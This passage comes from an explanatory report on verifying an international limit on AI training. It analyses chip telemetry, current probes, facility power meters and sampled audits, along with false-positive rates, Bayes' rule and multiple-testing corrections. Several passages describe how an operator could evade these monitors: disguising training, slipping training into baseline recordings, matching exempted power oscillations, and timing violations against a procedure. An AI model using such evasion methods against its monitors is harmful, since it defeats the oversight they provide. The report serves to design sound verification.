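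The update at the end of each training step was the most recognizable part of the signal, because the chip draws current differently while it rewrites the model's parameters. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, and accuracy fell only to about 95 percent with 256 times fewer samples per second. A treaty sensor might therefore be much cheaper than the laboratory one.

Even so, a probe on every chip would mean 200,000 probes for the illustrative fleet. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in the electricity supply of a whole facility. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive at different times and the servers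 keep regrouping them.

The rhythm drifts when chips slow down or overheat, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. They then search for the path through the frames that stays strongest while changing frequency only slowly. The detector's score is the average strength along that path, minus a penalty for changes of frequency.

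Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of simulated windows without a large training run would exceed it. At that threshold, the tracker caught every undisguised training run when the rhythm was fairly stable, and 96 percent when it drifted most. An older test, which looks for a fixed frequency, caught 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23 percent with moderate drift. Because they had written the simulations themselves, they could also approximate the Neyman–Pearson test, which is the best possible test. It caught every run, so the tracker fell at most 4 percentage points short of it.

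Each comparison used 200 honest windows, of which two were allowed to exceed the threshold. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could easily be 3 percent rather than 1 percent.

Even with a false-positive rate of exactly 1 percent per window, a compliant facility would produce about three flags a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's windows into a single test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms, compared with an expected two.

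| Detector | Evidence | Time per decision | Main result | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Real jobs on nine GPU models | 30 seconds | 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% detection | 3.06% per window |
| Current probe | 930 recordings from one H200 | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | No overall figure |
| Facility power meter | Simulation | 5 minutes | At least 96% detection | 1% per window, fixed in advance |
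| Facility power meter, windows combined | Simulation | 1 day | 87% detection of the best-disguised runs | 0.1% per run, fixed in advance |

The first three results are for operators who did not try to hide, and disguise lowered all of them. In the hardest cases, where the classifier had not been trained on that kind of disguise, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent for chip telemetry and between 48 and 88 percent for the current probe. The facility meter caught as few as 27 percent of individual windows, compared with 87 percent over a full day. The most effective disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result in a small-scale trial.

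Gargiulo and Kulp restored the probe's detection of disguised training to at least 98 percent by adding a second check. They set the check's threshold at the lowest value that added no false flags on their existing recordings. When they repeated this with some recordings held out, the check did add false flags on the held-out recordings. A threshold chosen to eliminate errors on one set of data will usually perform better on that set than on other data.

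### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector gets right, honest and violating cases together:

accuracy = *b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *F*)

Here *D* is the detection probability, *F* is the false-positive rate and *b* is again the base rate. In a laboratory, researchers set *b* by choosing which runs to record. About 60 percent of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, so their 98.2 percent mostly reflects how well the classifier recognizes training runs.

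If only one window in 1,000 were training, the same classifier at the same threshold would be 96.9 percent accurate. A disconnected detector that never raised a flag would be 99.9 percent accurate but useless to a verifier. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would fall much further than accuracy from the 97.4 percent that Rahman and Tajdari report.

The false-positive rate can't be worked out from Gargiulo and Kulp's result. An accuracy of 97 percent on 930 recordings means about 28 mistakes, and 420 of the recordings were inference or non-AI work. The false-positive rate was nearly 7 percent if every mistake was one of these 420 labeled as training, but zero if every mistake was a missed training run or a confusion between inference and non-AI work. A treaty could perhaps tolerate a rate of zero, but certainly not 7 percent. Even zero false flags in 420 recordings would show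 only that the rate was probably below 0.7 percent (3/420).

When researchers report both rates, dividing the detection rate by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which can be compared with the threshold of 100 in the worked example. A flag from the telemetry classifier has a ratio of 98.9/3.06, or about 32. Acting on it alone would not be justified under those assumptions, and a regulator would have to raise the classifier's alarm threshold, contrary to the advice to set it low. The facility meter's five-minute flag has a ratio of 96, just below 100. Its day-long alarm has a ratio of about 870 even against the best disguise, or 580 if calculated using the three false alarms that occurred in the simulation.

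### Honest work that looks like training

A false-positive rate applies to a particular collection of honest work and can be much higher on other work. Kimpson and colleagues tested their simulated meter on five loads that train no model and for which it had not been calibrated. Each of their three classifiers had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, all three classifiers flagged each of the five loads at least 97 percent of the time.

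Some of the five might well occur in an honest data center. One was a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle of heavy and light work, and another was inference on requests that arrive in regular waves. A third was the chip's own power management, which can make power consumption oscillate, as Kimpson and colleagues saw on a real A100 whenever its load varied. Servers that only read users' prompts, or that work through a large batch of stored requests, might also develop a training-like rhythm.

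Better classifiers would not solve this, because a detector that sees only power use will flag two loads equally often if their power patterns are the same, wherever its threshold is. The verifier could keep a list of known harmless oscillations for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. It would need access to the operator's hardware to compile the list and would lose some ability to detect training at the listed frequencies. Power-management oscillations should be less of a problem in larger clusters. Separate chips oscillate out of step, so their combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from synchronized training grows in direct proportion. With 10,000 chips, the ratio of the training signal to these oscillations would be 100 times higher than with one chip.

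Chip telemetry has a similar problem. Rahman and Tajdari considered a simple rule based on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, which is typically high in training. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 (35 percent) fell within the training range. Language models reading prompts were among the closest matches. They chose difficult cases on purpose, so the share would be lower in an ordinary data center, but the result led Rahman and Tajdari to use patterns over time instead.

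Another approach is to test whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector of this kind for one H200. It learns only from recordings of declared work and flags whatever differs from them. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1 percent of idle windows. When the chip did harmless but undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Under a treaty that requires operators to declare everything, those alarms would be correct, but they would not be evidence of training. The detector's score measures distance from the declaration. It can't be used to rank cases by how suspicious they are, because hidden training and undeclared scientific computing get about the same value.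 The Neyman–Pearson result applies to such a score only if the distance rises with the likelihood ratio.

### From test benches to data centers

The telemetry study covers the widest range of hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified more than 99 percent of undisguised work correctly. A classifier trained on a single model did much worse, especially when trained on consumer cards and tested on data-center chips. No experiment used more than eight GPUs, and the honest jobs did not include a service that answers many users at once, though a large share of a real fleet would be doing that work.

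Gargiulo and Kulp's probe has a more discouraging record. They published two versions of their classifier, one trained only on undisguised work and one also trained on examples of disguised training. Kimpson tested both on new recordings from the same model of GPU, made with the same type of probe at a lower sampling rate. The version trained on disguised examples caught the hidden training in every run of one difficult group, but it also flagged 100 percent of honest prompt reading. The other version flagged 2.4 percent of the prompt reading and completely missed the hardest hidden runs. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the published accuracy figures.

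Conditions on a single chip also change from day to day. In one exploratory test, Kimpson trained the detector on about four minutes of text generation and then tested it on more of the same kind of work. It flagged 29 percent of windows from other days, compared with 11 percent from the rest of the original run. Training on recordings spread over several days worked far better, but the false-positive rate still missed its 5 percent target. The idle recordings used to set the threshold happened to have unusually high scores, which raised the threshold and lowered the rate on text generation to 0.6 percent.

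That error favored the operator but did little harm, since the detector still caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that counted in the test. A similar mistake made the detector miss all 188. Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that taught the detector what declared work looks like but kept it in the recordings that set the threshold, which made the threshold far too high. The detector also raised no false alarms, so a verifier watching only the alarms would have seen no sign of a violation. A test with known training revealed the fault, because the working version flagged all of it and the broken version flagged only 0.17 percent. A treaty that specified only a maximum false-positive rate would have accepted the broken detector, so treaties should also require regular tests with known training. Those tests should include training that is hard to tell from declared work, because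 a detector that has lost some sensitivity can still catch the obvious cases.

These tests were also short. Kimpson combined neighboring windows so that one stray flag would not raise an alarm, and then recorded no false alarms on text generation. But the recordings lasted less than half an hour, and seeing no false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour.

The facility meter's results are the furthest from real conditions. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training power on published measurements, but they had to invent the model of inference power, on which the false-positive rate depends. Measurements from a single chip could not fill the gap, because a chip working alone never pauses to exchange results with others. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent. At a real facility, batteries or other equipment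 installed to smooth the load could also hide the rhythm from a badly placed meter. The 0.1 percent figure for the day-long test assumes that false flags in different windows are independent, but they would not be if an honest workload had a persistent rhythm.

The 3.06 percent for chip telemetry is the only one of these rates to come from a broad set of real jobs, and nobody has yet measured a large, busy data center over weeks. If that rate held for the illustrative fleet and every chip were in honest use, the verifier would receive about 6,000 false flags every 30 seconds.

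## Why most flags in a large fleet are false

A detector with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent clears about 97 of every 100 honest cases. The share of its flags that point to a real violation, called the positive predictive value (PPV), also depends on the base rate, so it need not be 97 percent.

As before, let *b* be the base rate, *D* the detection probability and *F* the false-positive rate. Of all the cases tested, a share *bD* are violations that the detector flags, and a share (1 − *b*)*F* are honest cases that it flags by mistake. Therefore

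PPV = *bD* / [*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applied to a flag.

Suppose the verifier runs Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier once a day on each of the 200,000 chips in the illustrative fleet. They measured its error rates on 30-second windows, and we assume the same rates hold for a single daily test. If every chip is in honest use, the verifier gets 6,120 flags a day, all of them false. If 2,000 chips are secretly training, it gets about 1,980 true flags and 6,060 false ones, so only about a quarter are real.

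| Chips secretly training | True flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,120 | 0% |
| 200 | 198 | 6,114 | 3% |
| 960 (banned run in a month) | 949 | 6,091 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 1,978 | 6,059 | 25% |
| 6,000 | 5,934 | 5,936 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 19,780 | 5,508 | 78% |

With 2,000 chips training, a classifier that caught all of them would raise the share of flags that are real only from 24.6 to 24.8 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it to 77 percent.

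The absence of a flag is much less informative than it looks. In the same example, the classifier misses only 22 training chips, so more than 99.9 percent of the unflagged chips are compliant, compared with 99 percent of the whole fleet.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security ran into this problem decades ago. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small network with a couple of dozen users that writes a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, which gives a base rate of about 2 intrusion-related records in 100,000.

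At that base rate, a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 honest record in 100,000 still produces one false alarm for every two real ones. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms are real. Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 events would then produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of all alarms would be real. At that point, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognize attacks. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed.

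Axelsson admitted that his base rates were "subjective at present". He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, and took his figure of 50 percent from research on power stations and other industrial plants. The formula holds for any inputs, but how bad the result looks depends on them. The treaty verifier has a better chance of noticing a change in the total, because the banned run would occupy 960 chips for a month, while Axelsson's intruder touches ten records in a million.

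### Alert overload in security centers

Later measurements support Axelsson's argument. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing facility. About 0.01 percent of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. The facility's security operations center, a nine-member team that reviewed security alerts, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which an automatic system handled from 2020 onward.

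Almost half of the alerts were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. The treaty equivalent would be harmless but undeclared work, and a more accurate detector would not remove such alerts. Despite the number of alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. Yang and colleagues warn that the one research center they studied has an unusually open network and may not be typical.

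False alarms also waste the time of the people who check them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a test with 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 simulated alarms, of which either 50 or 86 percent were false. The 86 percent rate is close to the share in the illustrative fleet when 960 chips are training. In the group with more false alarms, the median share of escalated alarms that were real was 33 percent, compared with 80 percent in the other group, and the work took about 40 percent longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught, but the test lasted under an hour, so it is weak evidence about whether people come to neglect warnings over months or years.

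Overloaded teams also narrow their detectors. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions for harmless activity 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87 percent of exceptions were still in force three years later, and they lasted about as long when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64 percent would let through any attacker who chose a suitable filename.

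A treaty verifier would face the same temptation. The harmless power oscillations proposed for facility meters would be listed as exceptions, and an operator could try to make its training's power draw match one of them. An expiry date on each exception would at least force the parties to review it.

Another approach is to rank the alerts so that analysts can work down the list until they run out of time. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by a weighted combination of severity and four patterns, such as how many alerts a machine had recently raised and how rare each type was. Across eight datasets, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The improvement is large, but the area under the curve is a poor guide to performance at the very low false-positive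 rates a treaty would need.

Language models have had mixed results when used to screen alerts before human analysts see them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that five common ways of organizing such a model missed between 40 and 70 percent of attack alerts. Most of the five usually dismissed an attack alert when their searches for more evidence found nothing. A new design, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges, missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to human analysts. However, the sample made attacks easy to identify, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2 percent of attack alerts. A treaty verifier's agent would also have much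 less to search, because the operator keeps most of its records private.

In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 works and still count the low base rate among the main causes of alert overload. They found little evidence from working security centers that the many proposed remedies work in daily use.

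### Repeated looks

Testing more often makes matters worse. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, the facility power meter described earlier has 288 chances a day to raise a false flag. If the windows are independent, the chance that it raises at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>288</sup> ≈ 94 percent

Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers test the results repeatedly as patients' data come in. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that testing ten times raises a 5 percent false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40 percent. The increase is smaller in a trial because each test reuses the data from earlier tests. McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07 percent per test brings the overall rate back to 5 percent.

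Dependence between windows would lower the 94 percent too, but not the average number of false flags. The false flags would bunch together, so a meter might raise none for a week and then raise them all day. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes simulating the monitoring process to set thresholds for such dependent tests.

Treaty monitoring also has no natural end point. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if the average wait for a false alarm is finite, a false alarm is certain to come eventually. If a fleet always complies, a verifier that reports the first alarm will be wrong every time, however long the wait. They therefore propose limiting errors per unit of monitoring time. Parties that could accept an average of half a false alarm over ten years would set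 the limit at 0.05 false alarms a year.

### Correcting for many tests

The oldest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. If the parties want at most a 5 percent chance of any false flag in a day, and the verifier tests 200,000 chips, the correction sets each test's false-positive rate at 0.05/200,000, or 1 in 4 million. The guarantee holds even if the tests are dependent.

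A less severe method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. (The share counts as zero when there are no flags.) Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, start from each test's *p*-value, the probability that an honest case would score at least as high. The verifier ranks the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* for which

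*p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ (*k*/*m*) × *q*

and flags the first *k* cases. Here *q* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Their example is a trial of a heart attack treatment with 15 comparisons, in which the difference in deaths had the fourth-smallest *p*-value, 0.0095. With *q* at 5 percent, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and the difference in deaths fails. Under the new rule the limit for the fourth rank is four times higher, 0.0133, and it passes.

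The power meter example from the previous section, which uses invented figures, shows how much each method reduces detection. Suppose that 2,000 of the 200,000 chips are running a hidden job and the verifier tests every chip once a day.

| Rule | Threshold (excess energy) | False flags per day | Chips with hidden jobs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-positive rate per chip, no correction | 4.7% | 1,980 | 1,500 | 43% |
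| False discovery rate of 5% | 7.3% | 27 | 524 | 95% |
| Bonferroni, 5% for the whole fleet | 10.1% | 0.05 | 43 | 99.9% |

The Bonferroni correction misses 98 percent of the violating chips. This may matter less for a treaty than it seems, because 43 flags a day that are almost certainly true would be ample reason to investigate. The correction is more harmful when the violation is small. With only 20 hidden jobs, the chance of even one true flag in a day would be 35 percent.

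A threshold of 1 in 4 million is also hard to check. By the rule of three used earlier for pilots, the verifier would need 12 million honest chip-days without a flag to confirm it, which would take the whole fleet 60 days to accumulate. Until then, the verifier would be assuming that honest chips' extreme scores follow a bell curve.

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold falls when many chips have high scores and rises almost to the Bonferroni level when few do. In a fully compliant fleet, either method would produce false flags on about one day in 20, or 18 days a year. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee only for independent tests, and tests on chips that share software and cooling are not independent.

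*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that some procedures for limiting the false discovery rate over the whole monitoring period raise the threshold with time, so a late change can take much longer to detect. An operator that knew a treaty used such a procedure could wait until, for example, the sixth year to cheat, when the violation might go undetected for longer.

### When rivals disagree about the base rate

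None of these corrections settles how suspicious the parties should have been to begin with. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

odds of violation after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The facility meter's day-long alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 870 against the best disguise tested. Suppose one government's prior probability that a site is hiding a training run is 1 in 10, and another's is 1 in 10,000.

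| | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the alarm | 10% | 0.01% |
| Probability after one alarm | 99% | 8% |
| Probability after two independent alarms | more than 99.9% | 99% |

After one alarm, the first government is almost sure of a violation, while the second still thinks a false alarm is far more likely. Both have reasoned correctly from their priors, but neither can prove its prior is right. A second alarm would bring their estimates closer only if it were independent of the first. If an honest workload caused the first alarm and was still running the next day, a second alarm would add almost no evidence.

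The monitored government may also already know whether a violation occurred. If it ordered a prohibited run, it is bluffing when it professes confidence in its own compliance. If it didn't, its confidence is justified, but it has no easy way to share what it knows.

The verifier could avoid part of this dispute by publishing the likelihood ratio instead of a verdict. To declare a violation, it has to combine the evidence with its own prior and its judgment of how bad each kind of error would be, and a rival can reject the declaration by rejecting either. The likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, so each government can apply it to its own prior. Engineers from both sides can still argue over how often compliant chips produce the signal, but they can measure that rate.

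A likelihood ratio can also correct a misleading verdict. *A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) showed that a result can be statistically significant at the 5 percent level while the hypothesis it seems to refute is still 95 percent probable. The power meter can produce a similar conflict. If the verifier averaged four independent readings per chip, the standard deviation would halve to 1 percentage point, and a 5 percent false-positive rate would put the threshold at 1.6 percent excess energy. A chip just above that threshold would be flagged, even though chips with hidden jobs average 6 percent. Its result would be about 3,400 times as probable from an honest chip as from a violating one. If the verifier published only the verdict, the result would count against the operator, even though the ratio is strong evidence in the operator's favor.

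But the likelihood ratio depends on two probabilities that are both uncertain. The probability of the signal under a violation depends on how the operator cheats. For the telemetry classifier, the ratio falls from 32 to about 14 if the operator uses the disguise that is hardest to detect. The probability under compliance can be even more uncertain. A five-minute flag from the facility meter has a ratio of 96 when the alternative is ordinary inference, but about 1 when the alternative is one of the harmless rhythmic loads that also set off the detector. The verifier would have to publish a separate ratio for each innocent explanation, and the parties could still dispute the prior probability of each one.

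Publishing detailed ratios could also help an operator evade the detector. When Rahman and Tajdari let their simulated evader study the classifier's inner workings, it escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time until they retrained the classifier. An operator given a precise ratio for every flag could vary its workloads and learn which changes lowered it. Reporting broad bands, such as "between 10 and 100", would reveal less, but would leave the second government in the example unsure whether its estimate of 1 in 10,000 should rise to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

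## Combining weak signals across chips and over time

Governments may agree on how to interpret several thousand flags even if they can't agree on one. Large numbers of chips are also the ones that matter for a treaty on training, because a single chip can't train much.

### The smallest violation that matters

At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of chip-days the run needs.

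| Size of run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in a month | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (draft treaty starts to require approval) | 290 | 10 | 1 |
| 10^24 operations (draft treaty's ban) | 29,000 | 960 | 79 |
| 10^26 operations (former US reporting threshold) | 2.9 million | 96,000 | 7,900 |

The 10^26 figure comes from US Executive Order 14110, which temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than that many operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

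A single deviant chip is not a treaty matter, because it would need 79 years to finish the run that the draft treaty bans and about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. It could perform 10^22 operations in under ten months, but the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored could do so far sooner.

This means the verifier doesn't have to clear every chip. Scher and Thiergart describe the general approach as classifying a significant portion of chip time as non-violating. The portion required depends on the threshold. To rule out a 10^26 run spread over a year, the verifier would have to account for 96 percent of the illustrative fleet's time. For a 10^24 run, it would have to account for 99.5 percent if the run lasted a month and 99.96 percent if it lasted a year.

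Rerunning a declared job shows what a chip was doing. But chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and an operator might hide illicit work among these extra operations. Scher and Thiergart point out that limiting the connections between groups of chips avoids this problem. A group that can't exchange data with the others fast enough can't have been part of a larger run, whatever else it did.

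### Testing the total

The telemetry classifier's 6,120 false flags a day are only an average for an honest fleet, and the daily number varies around it. With *N* chips, a false-positive rate *F* and independent flags, its standard deviation is

√[*N* × *F* × (1 − *F*)] = √(200,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694) ≈ 77

With no secret training, the daily total would fall between about 5,890 and 6,350 flags on nearly every day. A chip used for secret training raises a flag 98.9 percent of the time instead of 3.06 percent, which adds about 0.96 flags to the daily total on average.

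| Chips secretly training | Average total per day | Excess after 1 day (standard deviations) | Excess after 30 days (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 6,196 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 200 | 6,312 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 960 | 7,040 | 12 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 8,037 | 25 | 136 |

With 2,000 chips training, three flags in four are still false, so a flag on any one chip would not justify an accusation. But the total number of flags would be 25 standard deviations above the average for a compliant fleet, which would essentially never happen by chance. Disguising the training weakens the test, but even with the disguise that cut the classifier's detection rate to 43 percent, 960 chips training would still raise the total by five standard deviations in one day.

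Slowing a run down hides it only gradually. A 10^24 FLOP run takes 29,000 chip-days at any pace, so it always adds about 27,700 flags, while the random variation in the running total grows only with the square root of time. Spread over a year, the run would occupy 79 chips, and its flags would put the total 19 standard deviations above the average. The operator would have to stretch the run over 39 years to keep the excess below three standard deviations.

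These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the verifier knows the honest false-positive rate exactly. A pilot with 1,000 chips over 30 days would measure a rate of about 3 percent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Across the fleet, that error amounts to an uncertainty of 200 flags a day, and unlike the daily variation, it does not shrink as monitoring continues. The 920 extra flags from 960 chips would still be four times the combined uncertainty, but the 76 extra flags from 79 chips would stay within it however long monitoring lasted. The other large assumption is that false positives are independent, which is often untrue when many chips share one fault or update.

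The operator also has a motive to inflate the baseline by running some training while the verifier is recording honest work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 honest windows that set the threshold, detection of one form of hidden training fell from 100 percent to zero. Testing the monitor with known training did not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training.

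Taking readings over a longer period averages out random noise in a power meter, but it doesn't remove uncertainty about how much energy a chip uses per operation. That depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run its declared work using as little energy as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that even a perfect power meter could, in the worst case, fail to exclude hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) This is an upper bound, but one schedule they tested could hide at least 41 percent. With the strictest set of extra checks, including rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, the bound fell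 to 5.9 percent. If that share of peak capacity applied to the illustrative fleet, it would be enough for a 10^24 run in about a day.

### Random-sample audits

Recomputation gives much stronger evidence per case than telemetry, but it is too expensive to apply to every job. The verifier can check a random sample. If a share *p* of all records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

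1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

By the rule of three used earlier for pilots, *n* checks without a mismatch rule out a violating share above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A hundred clean checks rule out a share above 3 percent, and 3,000 rule out a share above 0.1 percent. The size of the fleet barely matters, so 3,000 checks are about as informative for ten billion jobs as for a million.

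Cankaya calculates this for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. The checks are zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way for an operator to prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 803 seconds on one GPU. The last column below converts the shares of requests into numbers of chips, assuming that violating work takes up the same share of chip time as of requests.

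| GPUs making proofs | Proofs per day | Requests sampled | Violating share ruled out by a clean day | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 in 160 million | 2.7% | 5,400 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1 in 16 million | 0.28% | 560 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.028% | 56 |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0028% | 6 |

Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much compute for a model 100 times larger, so the same assurance would require ten times as many GPUs. Even then, 1,000 GPUs (half a percent of the fleet) could rule out a hidden share equivalent to 56 chips, which would need 17 months to complete the banned run.

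The sample has to be unpredictable, because an operator that knew in advance which training steps would be checked could falsify only the others. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, the operator seals its record of every training step before anyone draws the random numbers that select steps for replay.

*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula by fabricating part of a training run, claiming segments that had never been computed, and then replaying ten randomly chosen segments. With a tenth of the segments fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35 percent of runs would pass, and the measured rates were 31 to 49 percent. With three-tenths fabricated, it predicts at most 3 percent, and the measured rates were 2 to 4 percent. The worst result was for one type of image model, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those, the replayed segments happened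 to include no fabricated ones, which larger samples make rare.

Cankaya assumes in the table that every check of a false record exposes it. If checks exposed false records only half the time, the verifier would need twice as many checks. Sampling also covers only work that left a record. A clean audit of 11,000 requests provides no evidence about chips whose traffic never passed a network tap, so Cankaya pairs the audits with physical inspection and an accounting of each machine's resources.

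### How many mismatches to accept

A more awkward assumption in the table is that honest records never fail. Suppose that 0.1 percent of them produce a mismatch because of faulty hardware or rounding. The chance of finding no mismatches in an audit of 3,000 honest records is then 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or 5 percent. If the rule required a clean result, the other 95 percent of honest audits would fail.

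Factories solved this problem long ago for batches of goods. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes a plan in which an inspector tests *n* items from a batch and rejects the batch only if more than *c* of them, the acceptance number, are defective. One way to choose *n* and *c* is to set how often a good batch may fail and how often a batch with a stated defect rate may pass.

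In the audit of 3,000 records, an honest operator averages three mismatches (3,000 × 0.001). The count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur. It exceeds seven in 1.2 percent of audits and exceeds eight in 0.4 percent. If the parties want at most 1 percent of audits of honest operators to fail, the acceptance number is eight.

Allowing for honest mismatches makes the test less sensitive. The alarm requires at least nine mismatches, so to catch a violator 95 percent of the time, the verifier needs an average of 14.4 per audit. Honest faults account for three of these, so false records must account for the other 11.4, or 0.38 percent of the 3,000 records checked. If there were no honest mismatches, the same 3,000 checks would catch a violator 95 percent of the time when only 0.1 percent of records were false.

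| Records checked | Mismatches accepted | Honest audits that fail | Violating share caught in 95% of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 95% | Not meaningful, since almost everyone fails |
| 3,000 | 3 | 35% | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.38% |
| 11,000 | 19 | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| 22,700 | 34 | 1% | 0.10% |

Getting back to 0.1 percent takes 22,700 checks, more than seven times as many. Ten times as many perfect checks can detect a share one-tenth the size, but once honest mismatches are common enough to accumulate, the detectable share falls only with the square root of the sample, to about a third. Cankaya's figures suggest that a daily audit of 11,000 records could rule out a share of 0.028 percent, but with these mismatches it would reliably catch only 0.15 percent, or about 300 chips. That is still enough to catch the month-long run on 960 chips, but the audit would probably miss the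 year-long run on 79, at least on any one day.

An acceptance number also gives an operator some room to cheat. If the operator's hardware were better than the treaty assumed and only 0.02 percent of its honest records produced mismatches, it could falsify another 0.1 percent and average 3.6 mismatches per 3,000 records. It would fail about one audit in 80. The parties could lower the acceptance number as an operator's mismatch rate fell, though operators might then have less reason to reduce that rate.

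### Accumulating evidence over time

A fixed-size audit produces a result only when it is complete. A treaty body would monitor continuously and want to stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, without the higher error rate that comes from repeatedly testing the data as they accumulate.

The simplest method is to wait for a signal to persist. Kimpson's monitor for a single GPU raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. It detected hidden training after a median of three seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate the illustrative fleet would have about 545,000 false alarms a day. Each window lasts five seconds and begins one second after the previous one, so five windows cover only nine seconds, and a harmless anomaly of a few seconds can affect all of them.

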